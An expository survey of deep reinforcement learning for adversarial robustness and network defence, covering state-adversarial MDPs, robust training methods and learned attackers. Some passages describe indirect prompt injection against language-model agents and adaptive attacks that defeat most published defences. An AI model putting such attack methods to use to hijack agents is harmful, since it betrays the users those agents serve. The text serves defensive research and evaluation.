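# Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adversarially Robust Models and Cybersecurity Defence

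## Reinforcement learning, attackers and the meaning of robustness

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The method has produced programs that play Go and video games above human level, and developers now use it to train language models. Security researchers use it to build models that keep working while someone is trying to make them fail, and to automate attack and defence on computer networks.

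### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

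Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, describes about the simplest network-defence example with a real choice. The system is normal, under attack or failed. At each step the defender can wait, defend (for instance by killing a process the intruder needs) or reset the system. While the system is normal, an attack begins with a fixed probability per step, and an attack in progress becomes a security failure with another fixed probability. Kreidl uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Defending has a small cost and sometimes stops the attack. Resetting has a higher cost because services go down, but it restores the system, though not always after a failure.

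A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, which is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0 for waiting, −2 for a defence and −10 for a reset. In one run, the defender waits while the system is normal, makes two unsuccessful attempts to stop an attack, and resets the system after it fails. The return is 0 − 1.8 − 1.62 − 7.29 = −10.71. If the first defence had worked and nothing further had happened, the return would have been −1.8. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

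With three states and three actions, there are only 27 fixed policies, and Kreidl finds the best one analytically. If defending is expensive or unreliable enough, letting attacks proceed and resetting after each failure has a lower long-run cost than defending against every intrusion.

Kreidl's solution assumes that the defender always knows the true state, but real defenders see only alerts, many of them false. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) accounts for this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models a single machine this way. The machine is healthy, compromised or crashed, and the controller, which can wait or recover the machine, sees only how many alerts the intrusion detector has raised. From the alerts it computes a belief, meaning a probability for each state.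 In Kreidl's terms, suppose the defender puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and a burst of alerts occurs in 80% of the steps with an attack and 10% of those without. After one burst, the believed probability of an attack rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), about 47%. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) uses the same kind of machine model and bases the recovery decision on a belief threshold. An intelligent attacker can exploit this reliance on alerts. In the 2025 paper, the attacker may deliberately set off false alarms to provoke unnecessary recoveries.

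Working by hand quickly becomes impractical as computer networks grow. In CAGE 2, a popular simulator of a network with 13 hosts, the defender observes 52 bits and has 145 actions, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). A problem of that size has too many policies to list, so a neural network replaces the table. It receives the observation and outputs a probability for each action.

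### How training changes the policy

Most of the relevant training uses one of two algorithms. Both make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and actions that turned out worse less likely. The difference between the actual and expected outcomes is called the advantage.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates an action's advantage, A, using a learned value function that predicts the return from each state. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then makes several passes over it. Too large a change would wreck the policy, so PPO tracks the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), where ε is typically 0.2. For example, if the old policy defended with probability 0.50, the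 objective stops improving once that probability rises to 0.60 when defending has a positive advantage, or falls to 0.40 when the advantage is negative. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

For a language model, the value function is usually another network of comparable size, which takes substantial memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of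 an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio, together with a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation because it gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. For security work, it matters more that a group produces no update when all its answers get the same reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the length of the update scales with the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G for k successes among G answers, so it is zero when every answer fails. If the chance of success is p, all the answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1−p)^G.

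Researchers also train attackers with GRPO. If an attacker succeeds once in a hundred tries and is sampled in groups of eight, 92% of its groups contain no success and so give it no signal. An extreme case occurred in tests of *RAISED* (2026), a training method meant to protect language-model agents. When a learned attack called PISmith was trained against the defended models, its reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness, because an attacker that never began to learn has tested the defence very little.

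### What the attacker may do

Any claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of defence is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. In Kreidl's example, the attacker might want to cause a security failure or a string of pointless resets. The attacker may or may not know the defender's policy, may be able to forge alerts or only to send ordinary traffic, and may be limited to some number of forged alerts an hour. The limits depend heavily on the field. In work on images, the attacker often cannot change any pixel by more than a small amount ε, whereas someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage.

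*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full threat model for language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads mail or web pages and carries out tasks with software tools. The attacker wants the agent to perform a task the attacker has chosen while it works for an innocent user. The attacker can plant text in the material the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. The user's instruction, the agent's past actions and the model's weights are out of reach, but the attacker knows how the defence works and can try repeatedly.

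The most common way to classify attacks is by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights, and can compute exactly how the output responds to each input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe what comes back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only the final output and so have a harder task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "grey-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence in any case. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that only something small and replaceable, like a key, should have to stay secret, because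 the design will leak sooner or later.

Attacks also differ in whether they use feedback. A static attack is written in advance and run once. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker observes how the target responds and revises the attack over repeated tries. The word "adaptive" alone causes confusion because, as He and colleagues point out, in machine-learning papers it describes attackers who know about the defence, while in security papers it describes attackers who refine their attack by interacting with the target. An attacker can know about the defence without refining the attack in this way, and vice versa.

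The attacks discussed so far happen at test time and manipulate the trained model's inputs without changing the model. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts part of the data or the model itself, and the damage stays in the finished weights. Reinforcement learning gives attackers more places to do this than ordinary classification because the agent collects its own training data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets. If an intruder can make failures look minor while Kreidl's defender is still learning, the defender will learn to wait.

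### Robustness as a worst case

Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π against attacker ν, and B for the set of attackers that the threat model allows. The robust policy is the solution of

max over π of ( min over ν in B of J(π, ν) ).

The inner minimum is the robustness of a given policy, meaning its performance against the worst-case attacker. Training addresses the outer maximum by searching for the policy with the greatest robustness.

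Kreidl's formulas for the long-run average cost per step show how robustness differs from ordinary performance. In an illustrative example, an attack begins with probability 0.1 per step, a defence works half the time and costs 2, a reset always works and costs 10, and an attack costs nothing until it causes a failure. An attack in progress causes a failure with probability 0.02 per step if the attacker is slow and 0.5 if the attacker is fast.

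| Defender's action while under attack | Cost, slow attacker | Cost, fast attacker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Defend | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Reset | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Waiting is best against the slow attacker, and defending has the best worst case. Suppose a tester averages over ten attackers, nine slow and one fast. Waiting averages 0.22 and defending 0.36, where lower is better, so the tester would choose waiting, which is the wrong policy against an opponent who can choose to be fast.

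This is why a good average against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language model defences with methods tuned to each. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise found that defences that stopped most static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. The two rates are not quite comparable, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. I would not rely on the size of that gap, but its direction agrees with the larger study by Nasr and colleagues.

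Tolerance of random noise is a weaker property than robustness, because nobody chooses the noise to make the system fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, while an opponent who searches for it may find it quickly. Generalisation to new tasks also differs from robustness. A defender trained on one company's network may perform badly on another's, even though nobody chose the second network to make it fail, and a policy that transfers well can still fail on particular inputs.

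Computing the inner minimum exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. Running an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may exist. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted attack can push the return below some level, gives a lower bound.

### The first attacks on trained policies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to study whether tiny input changes could break a trained policy. They trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms, then altered the screen images before they reached the network. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would weaken the policy's preference for its chosen action, then shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut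 the score by half or more in many cases.

Such small changes work because their effects add up. The policies took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. In a linear function with weights of equal size, changing every number by the same small amount in the harmful direction shifts the output 168 times (the square root of 28,224) as far as changing them by that amount in random directions typically does, because random changes mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but small changes to their input often have nearly linear effects.

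The attack did not need the target's weights. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also did harm, though less, even when a different algorithm had trained that policy. The smallest perturbations, with an ε of 0.001, are about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding would erase them unless the attacker added them after the image processing. Attacks that changed a few pixels a lot would survive rounding. One of them drew a fake ball below the real one in Pong, and the policy lost the point.

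*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared crafted perturbations with random noise. Noise of magnitude up to 0.02 barely affected a Pong agent, while crafted perturbations defeated it at much smaller magnitudes. Timing also mattered. Perturbing about 120 frames per game, at moments when the policy predicted that it would soon score, did far more damage than perturbing about 125 evenly spaced frames. Retraining on perturbed frames made the agent more resistant, including to perturbations of other sizes, but the experiments covered only one game and one fast attack method, and Kos and Song warned that slower methods might still succeed. Later work formalised the setting as the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary falsifies the agent's observations but not the true state.

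### Three roles for reinforcement learning

The Pong player is an example of a reinforcement learning policy that is itself under attack and needs hardening. Training is meant to solve the outer maximum by exposing the policy to an adversary while it learns.

Reinforcement learning can also supply the attacker. In He and colleagues' method, a language model writes injections and earns a reward of 1 whenever the target agent carries out the planted task. The developer collects the successful injections and trains the target to ignore them, with reinforcement learning or ordinary supervised examples. The learned attacker stands in for the inner minimum, so the defence depends on how close the attacker comes to the worst attack that the threat model allows. Some researchers train both sides at once, which is called self-play. Learned attackers are common in security research generally. *SoK*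 (2026), a survey of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, examined 66 papers, of which 15 dealt with generating malware that evades detection and 10 with testing web applications.

In the remaining role, the agent protects the machines around it in a computer network, as in Kreidl's example. Its opponent in training may be just a script. MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, has two such scripts. One heads straight for the critical server, and the other tries to compromise the whole network on the way there. A defender that masters both has solved the max-min problem for a set B with two members, but its score is little evidence of how well it would handle an intruder who behaves differently.

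## Policies that withstand falsified observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the formal model of attacks like the one on the Pong player. Most later training methods and attacks use this formulation.

### The state-adversarial decision process

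An SA-MDP has the states, actions, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ of an ordinary MDP, plus a set B(s) of the observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation from B(s). At each step the agent sees ν(s) and draws an action from π(a | ν(s)), and the next state depends on that action and the true state s. In experiments, B(s) usually contains every observation whose entries each differ from those of s by at most ε.

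Here, an opponent who knows the policy picks the observation that most degrades its performance, whereas false alerts in the POMDP arrive with fixed probabilities.

A Bellman equation expresses the value V(s) of a state, its expected return, through the values of the states that may come next. If the policy and the adversary are both fixed, they act together like a single ordinary policy, and the equation barely changes:

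V(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

For the strongest adversary against a fixed policy, the same expression gets a minimum in front:

When an adversary can falsify an agent's observations, the worst-case value of a fixed policy π satisfies V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]. The adversary replaces the true state s with the observation ŝ, from the allowed set B(s), that minimises the agent's expected return. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the reward and next state still depend on s.

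Zhang and colleagues prove that this equation has one solution, and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to it. So if there are few enough states to list, a computer can find a policy's exact worst case.

Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. In an SA-MDP, a stochastic policy can outperform every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best from every state.

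### Two states that the adversary can swap

A one-step game shows why. The true state is left or right with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

If the agent names the state it observes with probability q and the opposite state otherwise, its average reward is q when nobody interferes and 1 − q when the adversary always swaps the observation. The worst case is the smaller of these two values, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at q = 0.5.

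No other policy does better. Let x be the probability that the agent answers "left" after seeing left, and y the probability that it answers "left" after seeing right. If the true state is left, the adversary shows whichever picture makes "left" less likely, so the agent earns min(x, y). If the true state is right, the agent earns 1 − max(x, y). These two rewards add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 0.5.

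| Policy | Average, no attack | Worst case, true state left | Worst case, true state right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always say left | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Always say right | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tossing a coin earns at least 0.5 in both states, which no deterministic policy does. No policy is best from every state, because such a policy would need a 1 in both of the last two columns. Zhang and colleagues prove the general results with a longer game that has three states and a discount factor of 0.99. In that game, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 from each state without an attack and 0 with one, while tossing a coin is worth 50 either way.

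The example also shows that robustness can lower the reward when nobody attacks. An agent that follows its observation earns 1 without an attack, and it has to give up half of that to raise its worst case from 0 to 0.5. If attacks happen less than half the time, the agent earns more on average by following its observation.

How much performance a policy loses by being robust depends on whether the states that the adversary can confuse have different best actions. If two such states have the same best action, such as "left", robustness doesn't reduce performance. When the perturbation bound ε is small, most states that look alike have nearly the same best action, but there are exceptions, such as the moment when a Pong paddle has to meet the ball.

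### Why training on attacked observations did poorly

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. The developer alters each training image so that the current network misclassifies it, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. Several early papers applied this method to reinforcement learning by attacking an agent's observations while it learned.

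Zhang and colleagues tested training under attack in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where a policy controls a robot's joints and is rewarded mainly for moving forward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 3,168 when not attacked. Also without an attack, PPO earned 174 if it had been trained with attacks on half of its steps, and 6 if it had been trained with attacks on every step. On Atari games, this training lowered unattacked scores less but gave no protection against attacks. A Pong player trained this way dropped from 10 points to −21, the lowest possible score, when attacked.

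One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has no correct labels. An altered photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat", so a classifier can learn the right answer even from an image it got wrong. An agent has to discover good actions by trying them, and if it keeps falling over under attack, most of the experience it collects is of failure.

The attacks used in training were also weak. For PPO, the attacker searched for an observation to which the agent's value function assigned a low value. The attacker needs an observation that makes the agent act badly in its true state, and a low-valued one may not do that.

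The collapse on Hopper was probably partly due to the implementation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), much the same group repeated this kind of training and scored a respectable 2,755 on Hopper without an attack. Under the strongest attack, however, the agent scored 291, less than half of ordinary PPO's 636, so neither attempt produced a robust Hopper agent.

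In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish two weaknesses that a defence must address. The first is in the neural network, whose output can change sharply when its input barely changes. The second is in the policy itself and would remain even with a perfect network. They demonstrate the second on a small grid with a goal and some traps, using a policy stored as a table instead of a neural network. The adversary can only report a neighbouring square in place of the true one, yet it can repeatedly steer the agent into a trap. A policy that uses its earlier observations and actions gets a nearly perfect score against the same adversary.

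### Penalising changes of action

The defence from 2020 addresses the network. It starts from a bound on how much return the strongest adversary can take away:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with ŝ in B(s).

D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action probabilities under the true and falsified observations. It is 0 if the falsified observation leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and 1 if the two behaviours have no actions in common. The coin-tosser has a distance of 0 and loses nothing.

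Zhang and colleagues gave the constant α as 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects a small error in this formula, making α equal to 2/(1−γ)² times the largest reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so an attack can lower them by at most 200, and the bound is tighter than that limit only if D is below 0.01. The bound is useful in practice because it identifies a quantity for training to reduce.

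SA-PPO, the version for PPO, does this in the following steps.

1. The agent plays without any attack, and the algorithm records the states it visits.
2. For each recorded state, the algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that would change the agent's action most.
3. It adds the size of that change, multiplied by a weight κ, to PPO's usual loss and updates the network.

In MuJoCo, the policy outputs a mean for each joint's action and adds random noise with a fixed standard deviation. The penalty for one joint is half the square of the shift in its mean, measured in standard deviations. If the mean is 0.2 on the true observation and 0.7 on the worst falsified one, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty is ½ × ((0.7 − 0.2)/0.5)² = 0.5.

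The search in the second step cannot start by following the gradient at the true observation, because both the change and its gradient are zero there. One solution is to add noise to the gradient steps. Another is convex relaxation, which computes bounds on the network's outputs, layer by layer, that hold for every observation in B(s). These bounds overestimate the change, so reducing them also limits the real change. They can also serve as certificates for individual actions.

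SA-DQN applies the idea to deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. Here only a change of the top action matters. Let a* be the top action on the true observation. The penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }.

If a* has a value of 4.2 on the worst falsified observation and the next-best action has a value of 4.0, the bracket is −0.2. With c = 1, training widens the gap until it reaches 1.

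These were the results on MuJoCo in 2020, with the lowest return under five attacks in the "attacked" columns. SA-PPO used convex relaxation.

| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

On Pong, the attack took an ordinary DQN from a perfect 21 to −21, and SA-DQN kept its 21.

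Robust training improved results on Humanoid even without an attack, unlike in the two-state game. The game compares the best possible policies, whereas PPO was presumably well short of the best on Humanoid, which is hard to train. Smoother behaviour can help such a policy learn. On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, robust training lowered the reward without an attack. SA-PPO earned 3,632 in the 2021 tests, compared with 7,117 for ordinary PPO.

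### Training against a learned adversary

All five of those attacks use fixed rules to choose each falsified observation. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to choose them instead. If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the falsified observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and the optimal policy for that MDP is the worst-case adversary for that agent.

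In practice the adversary is a neural network trained with PPO. It outputs a change to the observation, which the program clips to the allowed size. Training the adversary requires running the agent many times, but not access to the agent's weights. Later papers call the attack SA-RL.

SA-RL plans ahead, which makes its attacks more damaging. On Ant, a four-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 5,687. Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack from 2020, cut this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped. SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

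Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) uses this attacker to harden the agent.

1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays against it and PPO updates the agent.
2. The agent then stays fixed while the adversary plays against it and PPO updates the adversary.
3. The two steps repeat until training ends.

While the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a POMDP, since it sees only a distorted version of the state. The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on the past, so Zhang and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a network with memory. In the two-state game, an agent that could see its rewards would notice an adversary who always swaps and start naming the opposite state. (An adversary who swapped half the time at random would still hold it to 0.5.)

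On Ant, under the strongest of six attack types, ATLA scored 33 without memory and 716 with it. Adding the smoothness penalty to the version with memory raised the score to 3,765, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. Memory did not help without an adversary in training, since that agent scored −513. The combination of ATLA, memory and the penalty also led on Hopper (1,772), Walker2d (3,239) and HalfCheetah (4,806). These results would be expected if the network and the policy are separate weaknesses, because the penalty addresses the network and the adversary addresses the policy.

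The experiment was careful for its time, but its results lasted only a few months. The group trained 21 agents for each method and task, attacked each with hundreds of adversaries, and reported the agent with median robustness.

### A stronger attack on the same agents

SA-RL has to choose a value for every number in the observation. This is manageable for Ant, which has 111 numbers, but not for an Atari screen with tens of thousands of pixels. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents PA-AD, an attack that splits the task between two parts.

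The first part, the director, is a reinforcement learning agent that observes the true state and chooses which way to push the victim's behaviour, for example towards moving the paddle down. The second part, the actor, does not learn. It uses the victim's weights to compute the allowed change to the observation that pushes the behaviour furthest in that direction. After the victim acts, the director receives the negative of the victim's reward. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director searches a much smaller space than SA-RL does.

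Sun and colleagues prove that some worst-case adversary always pushes as far as possible, and therefore that a perfectly trained director would find a worst-case attack. However, unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the victim's weights.

On Pong, PA-AD reduced a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 with an ε of only 0.0002. SA-RL, with the same amount of training, reduced it only to 20. PA-AD then attacked the robust MuJoCo agents. These are the returns on Ant. PA-ATLA is alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary, ATLA is the version with memory and the smoothness penalty, and the "largest change" attack picks the observation that changes the agent's action most.

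| Agent | No attack | Largest change | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Within each row, the agent and the size of the permitted changes stay the same, so the numbers fall because the attacks get stronger. A tester who stopped at the "largest change" attack would have reported no loss for SA-PPO, and stopping at SA-RL would have ranked ATLA slightly above PA-ATLA.

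Sun and colleagues ranked the agents by their average score across all attacks, which was a strong 3,745 for ATLA on Ant. If an opponent can choose the attack, the relevant figure is ATLA's lowest score, 220.

PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced ordinary PPO's return to −660, while PA-AD reduced it only to −356. On Hopper, PA-ATLA, which was trained against PA-AD, kept a return of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Both attacks are optimal in theory, but only if training is perfect. With real networks, each attack misses weaknesses that the other finds.

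### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an adversary alongside the agent roughly doubles the resources needed for training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), which instead uses ordinary, unattacked experience to estimate the damage an adversary could do.

For each state the agent visits, convex relaxation gives the set of actions that some permitted falsification might make it take. A second value network then learns the return under attack. Its training target for a step with reward r that leads to state s′ is

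r + γ × min over a in that set of Q_worst(s′, a).

Suppose the reward r is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the action values in the next state s′ are 10 for going straight, 8 for braking and −20 for swerving off a cliff. If falsified observations could make the agent brake but not swerve, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If they could also make it swerve, the target is 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. The agent can raise the lower target by making its network less sensitive to falsified observations in s′ or by keeping away from the cliff. The smoothness penalty alone encourages only the first.

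The policy's loss combines the usual reinforcement learning loss, a term that favours actions with a high Q_worst, and a smoothness penalty. WocaR-RL weights the penalty by the difference in value between the best and worst actions in each state, so the network is smoothest in states where a mistake would do the most harm. In Pong, these are the states where the ball is close to the paddle.

Because convex relaxation may include actions that no real attack can cause, the method is designed to give a pessimistic estimate. But a neural network learns that estimate from samples and can get it wrong, so the estimate is not a certificate.

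On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues reported that WocaR-RL achieved about 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with roughly half the training data and time. The PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, possibly because that gait suited the one attacker it had trained against, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body. On the Atari game BankHeist, WocaR-RL and SA-DQN both scored more than 1,200 points without an attack. Under the PA-AD attack, WocaR-RL scored 754 and SA-DQN scored 489.

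### 2,328 attackers for each agent

By 2026 the field had several penalties with different justifications, and people had noticed that they worked better together. Andam and colleagues explain why. They consider the smoothness penalty, WocaR-RL and RADIAL, a method that minimises the usual training loss under the worst action probabilities an attacker could cause. For each one they derive an upper limit on the gap between return without an attack and return under the worst attack. All three limits contain the smoothness penalty. For WocaR-RL, with the constant α from before, the limit is

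gap ≤ −(1/(1−γ)) × E[A_worst] + 2α × E[D],

where E is an average over the states the agent visits and A_worst is the advantage of its actions when an attacker controls what follows. WocaR-RL's own term takes care of the first part. Without a smoothness penalty, nothing holds down the second.

They also adjust the weight of the penalty automatically. The developer sets how much return the agent may lose under attack, say 20%, and the weight rises while the estimated loss is above that limit and falls while it is below. They call these methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint".

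Their test is far larger than the earlier ones. Each final agent faced 2,328 learned attackers (1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using SA-RL and 432 using Robust Sarsa). These came from 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds each. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216. A sweep for one method on one task took about 1,382 CPU-hours. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across the three kinds of attack.

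| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| WocaR-RL without the penalty | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL with the penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RADIAL with the penalty | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC, smoothness | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
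| RaC, RADIAL | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The second row tests WocaR-RL without the weighted smoothness penalty included in the published method, so it is not a result for that method as a whole. It does conflict with a claim in the 2022 paper, in which Liang and colleagues removed the penalty on Hopper and found that their method still outperformed its rivals. In the 2026 sweep, the version without the penalty scored 596 on Hopper under attack, about half the score achieved with the smoothness penalty alone. The two studies used different implementations and put different amounts of effort into their attacks.

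Large sweeps matter because a learned attacker can fail to learn, as PISmith mostly did in the tests of *RAISED*, and its success depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. If one attacker in 200 finds an agent's weakness, and attackers are independent draws, a test with 30 attackers has a 14% chance of including a successful one, a test with 216 has a 66% chance, and a test with 2,328 is nearly certain to include one. A small test can therefore miss a weakness, though any weakness it finds is real. A larger test can also change how defences rank, if one is beaten by almost any attacker and another only by a rare one.

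Andam and colleagues first screened their candidate agents with 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarded those that did poorly. The Walker2d agent with the plain smoothness penalty passed, but the full sweep then reduced its score from 6,129 to 401.

There are three reasons to discount the good results somewhat. For each method, the table shows the candidate that did best under attack, whereas the 2021 study reported the median of 21. The returns also vary widely between episodes, and the 4,644 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,333. Finally, the tolerance is not guaranteed in practice, because the training procedure leaves out some terms of the limit and estimates its constants from the rewards the agent happens to see. The RaC smoothness agent on Hopper, for example, had a tolerance of 20% but lost 53%.

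Progress has been uneven. The HalfCheetah and Walker2d agents at the bottom of the table keep most of their return against a far more thorough search than anyone ran in 2021. On Hopper, the best result is 1,487, about the same as PA-ATLA's 1,529 five years earlier, though PA-ATLA faced fewer attackers.

### Filtering the observations instead

Some defences clean up the policy's observations without changing the policy. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) is a software library and benchmark that covers many of these defences. The researchers trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on a lunar-landing game and a motorway-driving game. They tested each agent under every combination of four attack conditions, including no attack, and eight defence conditions, giving 192 configurations. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well, averaged over several attack sizes,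 as it did with no attack and no defence.

Averaging the last three observations was the most dependable filter on the landing game. It raised SAC's score from 0.59 to 0.75 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes ten small gradient steps. Other filters did more harm than the attacks. The fast gradient sign method lowered the DQN lander's score to 0.79, and adding a detector that replaces suspicious observations lowered it further, to −2.02. On the motorway, the attacks had no noticeable effect on SAC, but the averaging filter cut its score to about 0.54 and the detector to about 0.16.

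The evidence that some filters harm an agent is stronger than the evidence that others help, because a harmful filter ruins the agent whatever the attack, while the helpful ones have withstood only three simple attacks. Those attacks were designed against the policy alone, without accounting for the filter. None is optimised for long-term effect, as SA-RL and PA-AD are, and the attacks that SA-PPO on Ant withstood easily also lacked this.

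High scores can also have causes other than robustness. The PPO lander scored above 1 under all three attacks because, as Mohan and colleagues note, it performed poorly even without attacks and small disturbances sometimes helped it. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter, probably because its actions depend very little on its observations, like those of the player in the two-state game who always says left.

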